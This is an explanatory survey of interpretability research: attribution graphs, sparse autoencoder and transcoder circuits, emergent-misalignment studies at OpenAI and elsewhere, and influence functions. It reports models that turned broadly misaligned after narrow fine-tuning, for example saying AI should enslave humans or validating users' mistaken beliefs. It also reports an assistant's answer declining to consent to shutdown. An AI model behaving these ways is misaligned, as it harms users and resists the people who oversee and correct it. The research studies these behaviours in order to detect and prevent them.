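One of the graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The first latents represent each number's last digit, exact value and approximate size. One path then contains a latent that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, which leads to latents for sums ending in 5. In parallel, other paths estimate the size of the sum, for instance as roughly 92. The last digit and the estimated size together give 95.

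The latent for "6 plus 9" is an intermediate step that the architecture requires. A latent's pre-activation is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its values for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its values for 1+3 and 2+4. If it is positive for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be positive for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

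When the Anthropic team asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph shows a different procedure. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to do it.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of latents to the negative of their original values. Negating the latents for the final 6 suppressed the path for the last digit and left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9. By the same reasoning, negating the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, which has the last digit of 6+6, but the model answered 91.

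Like the graph, these interventions hold attention patterns fixed, so both can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to one token and not another. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

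The Anthropic team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. This figure is the researchers' judgement, not a measured rate of correct explanations. The team also said that the examples it published were successes. Anthropic later released open-source tools for tracing graphs.

### When an intervention changes which latents are active

Researchers also use attribution graphs to predict the effects of interventions. An edge measures how much one latent contributes to a later one, so it should also predict how the later latent would change if the first were set to zero. But a graph contains only the latents that were active on the original prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested what happens when an intervention changes which latents are active.

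Li used pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest positive pre-activations. In five public TopK pairs, zeroing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a latent by a tenth did so in 19% to 25% of cases. These changes are frequent because some inactive latents are always just below the cutoff.

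An example with three latents and K = 2 shows why this matters. Suppose an intervention lowers B's pre-activation by 0.2 and raises C's by 0.2:

| Latent | Pre-activation, before → after | Activation before | Standard prediction | Actual activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.1 → 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 → 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The standard graph applies the predicted changes only to latents that were already active, so it misses B switching off and C switching on. Li divides the length of the prediction's error by the length of the true change in activations, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. In this example, the standard prediction scores 0.96, although the pre-activations moved by only 0.2. In the five public pairs, latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

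A latent's margin is how far its own pre-activation must move, with the others held still, before it switches on or off. C's margin is −0.1, because it begins 0.1 below B. Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the predicted changes to every latent and then repeats the selection:

standard graph: new activations = old activations + predicted changes to the active latents

margin graph: new activations = TopK(old pre-activations + predicted changes to all latents)

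The median error after zeroing one latent fell from 0.739 to 0.121 for the pair of SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and from 0.774 to 0.032 for the pair in Pythia-160M. Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the part of the model between the two SAEs is linear along the intervention, so its remaining error comes from curvature. A control confirmed that repeating the selection was the important step. When Li updated every latent but kept the old cutoff, the median error for layers 3 and 4, pooled across three intervention strengths, was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

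The standard graph did much better with ReLU SAEs, where its error was 0.075. A ReLU latent rises smoothly from zero when it switches on, whereas a TopK latent jumps to at least the cutoff. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, whose latents also jump, but each at its own fixed threshold, so one latent can't directly displace another. Li didn't measure JumpReLU pairs, so the figure of 74% to 89% may not apply to Anthropic's graphs.

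The margin graph has limited practical use for now. On a data-centre GPU, using it to predict 48 interventions at one token took 10.3 milliseconds, while running them exactly took 2.9. Its accuracy advantage also shrinks when several latents change together. When Li zeroed all 16 active latents of the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, higher than the standard graph's 0.631.

More seriously, better predictions of the latents gave worse predictions of the model's output. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms in subject–verb agreement. Over 4,893 interventions, the standard graph's average error was 0.146. The margin graph's was 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

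The reason is the SAE's error term, the part of the activation that its latents don't capture. In the example above, swapping B for C removes 2.1 units of one direction and adds 2.2 of another. If the directions are at right angles, the swap makes a change of about 3, even if the model's activation has hardly moved. In the public TopK pairs, the change from latents switching on and off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation. Normally, the error term changes too and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the old error term, so the excess reached the output. Even perfectly predicted latents would presumably have done badly in this test.

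This was one task and one pair of SAEs, but the explanation suggests that many of the switches are artefacts of how a TopK SAE represents an activation. If so, the margin graph is better for predicting which latents will be active, and the standard graph may be better for predicting behaviour.

Which latents pass the cutoff also depends on the random seed used in training. Li trained SAEs from several seeds and rebuilt one SAE's graph from another's, writing each latent as a combination of the other SAE's latents. This recovered 85% of the graph, measured by its squared edges, but only 47% when the other SAE's graph was limited to its own active latents. Most of the missing part involved latents just below the cutoff. Two researchers using different seeds could therefore draw noticeably different graphs of the same computation.

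### Circuits of neurons

Neurons leave no error term because they are part of the model. Researchers had mostly rejected them because a circuit seemed to need far more neurons than latents in Marks and colleagues' comparison. That comparison counted the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons, though those coordinates are arbitrary.

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, repeated the subject–verb tests in Llama-3.1-8B with the block's actual neurons, before the output matrix mixes them. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller when the researchers scored components with integrated gradients, but the gap closed when they switched to the relevance-based method RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with circuits of SAE latents. In two Gemma-2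 models, the neurons again came close to the SAEs.

The result depends on both changes, so it doesn't mean that the earlier researchers had misread their data. It also covers only short sentences with a simple grammatical rule. To try something harder, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a question Anthropic had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. Their circuit had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups Anthropic had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing any of the six groups except "state" changed the top answer.

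Picking neurons by their descriptions makes a neat explanation more likely and leaves more than 200 neurons unexplained. A test of one neuron from the "say a capital" group provides stronger evidence. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of that neuron alone could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state.

Neurons may do so well because transcoders relearn many of them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of each transcoder's latents but 58% to 83% of all activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

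Other latents were less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from two seeds, most of the latents that appeared in both were neuron features. This changed little when the transcoders were larger. A transcoder with a million latents shared only about 22,000 with its counterpart from the other seed, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

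They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output, with that of the MLP block it imitates. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for the remaining features. This difference is partly a result of how they defined neuron features, which they selected for having weights like the block's own. The comparison of seeds is better evidence, since two training runs need not converge on the same neurons.

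In a preliminary analysis of two cross-layer transcoders for small models, the latents that relied most on writing to later layers resembled neurons least. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a hint that the connections across layers don't reflect how the original model computes. If so, the shorter paths in Anthropic's attribution graphs may leave out steps that the model takes.

They also built replacement models that kept only the most active neurons and corrected the result with a trained linear map. These models matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's next-token predictions.

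Transcoders still have some advantages. At high activations, neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents, but at lower activations they are harder to interpret. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. In the layer examined, Gemma 3 4B has no single neuron for "red". Three polysemantic neurons together represent it, and some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons into a clean "red" direction. In attribution graphs built from the public Gemma transcoders, more of the influence passed through identifiable units, and less through error terms, than in graphs built from a similar number of neurons.

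### Consistent across examples or specific to a task

A graph or circuit is more useful if it describes how a model does a task in general. Li and Subramani, whose comparison of attribution methods appeared earlier, tested whether circuits do this in May 2026, using two measures. For each of six tasks, they took 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% of components on each example as its circuit. The task's circuit is the set of components found in at least half of these example circuits.

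Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 100 neurons and 4 of them are in the task's circuit, its consistency is 4%. Specificity compares two ablations:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

Across five models, circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks had a median consistency of 89%, but an average specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points. Circuits of neurons had a consistency of 4% and a gap of 29 points. These figures come from EAP-IG, and RelP gave the same contrast. Whole blocks seem to perform general functions that every task needs, while the neurons that matter vary from one example to the next.

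Latents might have offered a middle way. Li and Subramani repeated the tests in Gemma-2-2B with SAEs on the residual stream. The gap is now a percentage of each task's original accuracy:

| Circuit made of | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

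Most of the latents' advantage in consistency came from the addition task, where latents reached 41% and neurons 4%. Using SAEs with four times as many latents made little difference.

The latent circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. Arora and colleagues found that the two kinds of circuit are about the same size, but the cutoffs explain much of the disagreement. Li and Subramani kept 10% of all 239,616 neurons on each example, or about 24,000. For the SAEs, they kept 10% of only the latents with a nonzero score, or between about 1,100 and 3,100. The neuron circuits therefore started out 8 to 22 times larger. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the behaviour, which is a fairer test of size. Still, ablating Li and Subramani's smaller set of latents did about as much damage as ablating the neurons, so latents may have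 some advantage when the aim is to disrupt a behaviour.

On the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. A graph for one prompt could include the latents that select the name in that prompt, but a researcher would have to trace other prompts to learn whether any of those latents matter in them too.

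## Tracing misaligned answers to latents at OpenAI, 2025

A graph of a single prompt is of limited use for explaining a behaviour that appears on many unrelated prompts. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI looked for the latents behind one such behaviour, emergent misalignment, by averaging over many prompts and answers.

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained to give bad answers on one narrow topic starts to misbehave on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the original case, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none, and the newer GPT-4.1 reached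 about 50% after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, for instance for teaching. Bad advice can have the same effect as insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

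### Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with model diffing. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens.
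2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents, adding the latent's direction to the activations at every token, and had another model grade the answers.
4. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried a range of steering strengths and chose the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten most effective latents.

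The most effective latent was the "toxic persona" latent, which OpenAI calls "misaligned persona" in its summary. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comic villain. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in one trained on bad legal advice.

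Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learned this persona from its training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens it because a villain is likely to give bad advice. The model would then also pick up the villain's other habits. One experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning strengthens the persona. Steering the original model with the latent made every bad-advice dataset easier to predict, so strengthening the latent would lower the training loss on those datasets.

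Their ranking also shows a weakness of the method. The persona latent had only the tenth-largest increase in activation, and the other nine latents ranked between 31st and 573rd. A search of the top 100 would have missed six of the ten. Activation differences narrowed two million latents to a thousand, but steering was needed to identify the ten. A latent can become more active because the model's tone has changed, without having much effect on whether the answer is harmful.

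Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same problem in four open-weight models. They took the 200 latents whose activations had risen or fallen most and used their labels to choose about 30 candidates per model. About 20% of the candidates could cause misalignment, but a latent's rank by activation change did not correlate with how well it steered the model. The labels were more informative than the rank. In three models, steering with the chosen latents produced misaligned answers at average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for random latents from the same pool.

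Model diffing also requires a second, closely related model that doesn't misbehave. Such a model is easy to find after a brief fine-tuning run on one topic, but after long training on many tasks, thousands of latents might have changed for unrelated reasons.

### Scoring two answers to the same prompt

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) rank latents using only the misbehaving model. They sample several answers to the same prompt and pair a bad answer with a good one. For each latent, they then subtract its estimated contribution to the good answer from its estimated contribution to the bad one.

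Let L be the log-loss of an answer, which is higher when the model considers the answer less likely. If aₜ is the activation vector at token t of the prompt and vᵢ is the direction of latent i, then aₜ · vᵢ measures how far the activation points along that direction. Mean ablation replaces this number with its average over a large set of prompts, ā · vᵢ. The exact effect is

ΔL = L(after replacing aₜ · vᵢ with ā · vᵢ) − L(original)

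A positive ΔL means that the latent had been making the answer more likely. With about two million latents to score, they use the first-order estimate from attribution patching:

score = −(gₜ · vᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · vᵢ)

where gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to the activation vector. If the gradient along the latent's direction is −0.2 and the activation is 3 above average, the score is −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6. Ablation should therefore raise the loss by about 0.6. If L is the total loss over the answer, the answer becomes about 0.55 times as likely.

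The final score is the bad answer's score minus the good answer's score, averaged over the tokens of the prompt and then over many pairs. These four invented latents show what it picks out:

| Latent | Activation relative to average | Gradient, bad answer | Gradient, good answer | Score, bad answer | Score, good answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | +3 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
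| Fluent English | +5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unused threat | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful adviser | −3 | +0.2 | +0.05 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The latent for fluent English has the highest score on the bad answer, but it has the same score on the good answer, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero. The subtraction works like the logit difference, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. Both answers follow the same prompt, so at the prompt's tokens the activations are identical and only the gradients can differ.

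For the same reason, the method can't attribute any of an answer to a latent that becomes active only after the model has begun to write. If the first sentence of an answer happened to be hostile and a latent then kept the answer hostile, the scores for the prompt would not reflect that latent's role.

The calculation also skips the SAE's encoder and uses the projection onto each direction instead of the latent's activation. This avoids the zero gradients of inactive TopK latents. But the two million directions lie in a space with far fewer dimensions, so many overlap, and a latent can receive credit for activity along a neighbouring direction.

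### Two kinds of bad answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. Many were obviously related to misalignment. According to the logit lens, the first latent's direction was closest to "outrage", the second's to "murdering" and the fourth's to "fraudulent".

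In the second case, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers used 148 pairs and again kept the top 100 latents.

To test both lists, they steered the misbehaving model away from each latent, steered a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and graded the new answers. They repeated this with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. In both cases and both directions, more of the latents chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

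This gain is practical because a better list of 100 means fewer wasted steering tests, which take far more computation than scoring. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the gradient, because the attribution scores used answers that a grader had already sorted into good and bad, while the activation differences used no such labels. A fairer comparison would also rank latents by how much their activations differ between the good and bad answers.

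### The provocative latent

The same latent came first in both cases. It was also the most effective latent for steering in either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. (The first figure must be in percentage points, since the model being steered had shown no misalignment.)

The logit lens links the latent to words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". The web passages that activate it most are long, emotional arguments about politics, and steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

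Finding one latent behind both hostility and excessive agreement is surprising. Both models may have become more prone to extreme statements, such as endorsing violence in one conversation and wildly endorsing a user's theory in another. The steering results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that strong steering towards extreme language might make almost any model fail both tests, whether or not extremity was the original problem. The latent ranked first in both attribution rankings, which counts against the simpler explanation because those scores come from answers the models gave without steering.

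### Could cause and did cause

Steering shows that a latent can cause a behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the latent caused that behaviour in the answers under investigation, because researchers choose how strongly to steer and do so at every token. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, steering with a single latent made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%, so steering at that strength evidently does something that fine-tuning did not. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument".

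Steering a misaligned model away from a latent comes closer to showing what the model was relying on. But strong negative steering can take the activation far below its normal range, and strong steering towards politeness might suppress bad answers whatever their cause. Vetter and colleagues also found that the latents best at causing misalignment were not reliably the best at removing it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw a similar distinction between gradients and attribution. The gradient alone finds latents that could make an answer more likely, such as the unused threat in the table, which would be an excellent choice for steering. Attribution also requires the latent's activation to differ from its average, so it is better suited to finding what produced the answer. They therefore recommend scoring answers that the model itself sampled. If another model or a researcher wrote the answer,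 the scores would show what could lead the model to give it, even though the model never did.

The attribution score therefore addresses the right question, but the steering test used to check it addresses the other one. Exact mean ablation would be a closer check. For the top 100 latents and 35 pairs, ablating each latent at all the prompt's tokens and recomputing the loss of both answers would take 7,000 forward passes, without sampling or grading new answers.

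### Blocking latents during training

Another way to test whether a latent matters is to stop fine-tuning from changing it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a penalty whenever any of 20 chosen latents moved in the direction associated with misalignment. They chose the latents by steering tests, much as in OpenAI's first method. Across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%, but reduced the models' tendency to give the narrow bad advice by only about 4%. Penalising the 20 latents whose activations changed most reduced emergent misalignment less, and penalising random latents did not reduce it.

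These results are better evidence than steering that the chosen latents are involved in how misalignment normally develops, but it can also develop in other ways. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty. A new search of the same layer found other latents that could steer the model, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a small set of activation directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To find them, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then compared the activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original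 model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so this result does not prove that they are both necessary and sufficient. The broad misalignment may have disappeared only because the model never learned the narrow behaviour it normally generalises from. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result is more informative on this point, because their models still learned to give bad advice.

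### Latents that fine-tuning weakens

The first OpenAI study concentrated on latents that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering the misaligned models towards several of these could restore good behaviour. Many were related to answering questions or giving advice.

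The latent whose activation fell the most was also the most effective. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other restoring latents increased incoherence. This latent is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply, and the web documents that activate it most are instructional explanations. The researchers call it the "assistant persona" latent.

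Steering the original model away from many of the best restoring latents did not make it very misaligned. OpenAI describes these latents as protective, in contrast to the persona latents that actively drive misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in open-weight models. In the Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

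The attribution formula can find latents like these, which a ranking by increased activation would miss. The careful adviser latent in the table is 3 below its average, and raising it would make the bad answer less likely, so it receives the same score as the villain latent. Mean ablation would raise it to its average, which is a milder version of the steering that restored these models.

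## Influence functions, from whole answers to single latents, 2017 to 2026

The OpenAI researchers knew which dataset had caused emergent misalignment because they had chosen it, but a developer whose model misbehaves after training on a mixture of sources has to find which examples are responsible. Retraining without each example in turn would take too much computation, so influence functions use a single trained model to estimate what the result would be.

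### The influence formula

Influence functions are an old tool from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to neural networks. Suppose training gave one example, z, slightly more weight. If L(z) is the model's loss on z and f is the output metric, the rate at which f would change is

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. ∇L(z) points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. Training on z moves the weights the opposite way, which is why there is a minus sign. This change is small if the model already predicts z well, so examples with a high loss tend to have more influence.

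H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move once the loss on all the other examples is taken into account. Along a direction where the loss has a curvature of 4, a push of 1 moves the weights by 0.25. Where the curvature is 0.1, the same push moves them by 10, because the loss on the other examples rises more slowly. ∇f then converts this movement into a change in the output.

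A simple example is a model that always predicts the same number, its single weight θ. If the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the loss on each example z is ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to the average, 4. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the example's influence on θ is 6. Deleting it lowers its weight in the average loss from ¼ to 0, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 6 × ¼ = 1.5. The average of the remaining numbers is 2, so θ actually falls by 2. With 1,000 examples instead of four, the formula would be off by only 0.1%.

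Koh and Liang found that influence estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. In a similar classifier that told 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the two images were so different. A search for similar images would not have identified these training images as harmful.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

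The obstacle is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every weight in the model. For a model with 810 million weights, H has more than 600 quadrillion entries. Iterative methods avoid writing the matrix out, but they often need thousands of steps for each output, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It replaces H with a close relative that never has negative curvature, and then simplifies that matrix:

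1. It treats the layers as independent, so each weight matrix has its own, much smaller Hessian.
2. The gradient for any one weight is the activation coming into it multiplied by the gradient at its output. EK-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently. Two small matrices then describe the layer, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do.
3. The two small matrices supply a set of directions in weight space. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from real gradients, which corrects some of the error from the second step.
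4. To apply the inverse, it splits a gradient into its parts along these directions and divides each part by the curvature there, plus a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its exact Hessian has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers instead. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, it was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and far faster when they had several outputs to explain. Leaving out the Hessian gave clearly worse results. Without it, the top-ranked training texts for an 810-million-parameter language model had no noticeable relationship to the answer.

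The formula also needs a gradient for every training text, and computing these for the whole corpus takes as much computation as training the model. To reduce the work, Grosse and colleagues used each gradient for many answers and searched a sample of at least 10 million passages.

### Which texts influenced a refusal to be shut down

They studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They measured each text's influence on the log-probability of a complete answer, so an influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text in the training data would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. For eight answers they examined in detail in the largest model, no text scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the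 answer. A small share of the data therefore mattered much more than the rest, but the models were not reciting a handful of passages.

The clearest pattern was that the link between an answer and its most influential texts became more abstract as models grew. In one exchange, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top texts only shared words with this answer, such as a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely as the crew prepares to leave. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, the smallest model's top texts included a legal document about the clips that hold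 up a lift, while the largest model's included worked mathematics. English texts had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown exchange in the smallest model, but their influence increased in larger models.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. The evidence is indirect because a larger, fine-tuned assistant wrote the answers, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had not been fine-tuned. The scores show how a model could learn to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

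Influence depended on the order of phrases in a training text, which fits poorly with the picture of abstract generalisation. A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero. A text that mentions George Washington and then calls him the first president would therefore do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was".

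### What the scores approximate

Several studies have questioned whether influence scores are reliable in deep networks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, cite findings that the scores are fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate in larger networks. One reason is that the formula assumes training ends at a single best set of weights. A large network has many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

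*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers a reply. It divides the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts and traces most of it to three that come from those false assumptions. The scores are a much better match for a different experiment, which starts from the trained model and finds new weights that minimise

change in the outputs on the training data + ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × (distance moved by the weights)²

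Here ε is the extra weight given to z, and λ sets how strongly the model's weights are held in place. The result is called the proximal Bregman response function. According to Bau Lab's introduction *Importance of training data points*, the remaining two sources of error are orders of magnitude smaller.

This reply defends the calculation by changing what it is meant to estimate. An influence score estimates how the finished model would change if one nudged it towards an example while keeping everything else nearly fixed. How the model would have turned out without that example is a separate question that depends on the whole training run, since early changes can alter everything that follows. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores only against the nudging experiment, and they expected influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

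### Training data for one attention head

Whether influence functions can say anything about how circuits form is the question that Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, took up in January 2026. They changed the formula in two ways. A measure of what one component does replaces the loss on a test answer, and the gradients and the Hessian cover only that component's own weights:

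influence of z on the component = −∇f(component) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive score means that training on z should strengthen the component's function.

Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments concern induction heads. If a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. To measure this, they gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens and computed how much the head's output added to the logit of the token to be copied. They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. For these, f was the average attention to that token.

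They retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, using the original settings and data order. Scoring the whole training corpus would have taken too much computation, so they scored every sample only from the period when each head forms. For the smallest model's induction head, they scored about a million samples and selected the 100,000 with the highest influence. In one experiment they stopped the selected samples from updating the weights, and in another they inserted extra copies of those samples. They usually selected at most 10% of the scored samples, but they repeated about 12% for the 160-million-parameter model's induction head.

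Removing the selected samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking texts. It suggests that influence functions can capture something about how circuits form, at least in small models over a short stretch of training.

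The top samples for induction heads were full of repetition, which a model can predict well by copying what followed the last occurrence of a token. Many were XML files or LaTeX documents, and others were code, database records or nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". But repetition alone doesn't explain the scores. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and similar subject areas and entropy, and the samples chosen by influence still sped up the head's development more.

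The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers had removed or repeated the influential samples. Induction scores rose noticeably even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples in a training interval. These results support the claim that the influential samples determine how quickly the head forms, which is narrower than Chen and colleagues' description of them as both necessary and sufficient. Models can learn the same skill from much of the other data, but more slowly.

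The effects also extended to other heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, samples that strengthened one induction head tended to strengthen others, and in the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others took over. The influence score covers only direct effects on one head's weights, so it misses any effect that passes through an earlier component, such as the previous-token head that supplies an induction head with information.

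The models' in-context learning grew stronger or weaker along with their induction heads. It was measured by how much better the models predict tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. They admit that repetitive text might instead improve the use of context through several components at once, in which case removing it would damage all of them.

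They also used the finding to make training data, by having a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the training interval by about 10% to 16%. Patterns from the smallest model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns did, so developers might be able to use a tiny model to find useful data.

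There is much less evidence for SAE latents. Chen and colleagues list the top samples for two latents in Pythia-70M, one set containing LaTeX formulas and the other many line breaks. These lists are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by retraining. The proposed calculation takes gradients with respect to the latent's encoder and decoder weights, but those weights belong to the SAE, which is trained after the language model is finished. A score based on them may describe which texts would change the SAE's latent, rather than which texts taught the language model the concept.

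### Influence on a direction

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) avoids that problem by using a direction in the model's activations as the target and taking gradients with respect to the language model's own weights. It replaces the test answer's loss with f = v · a, where a is the activation vector at one layer and v is the direction, which can come from a probe or an SAE latent.

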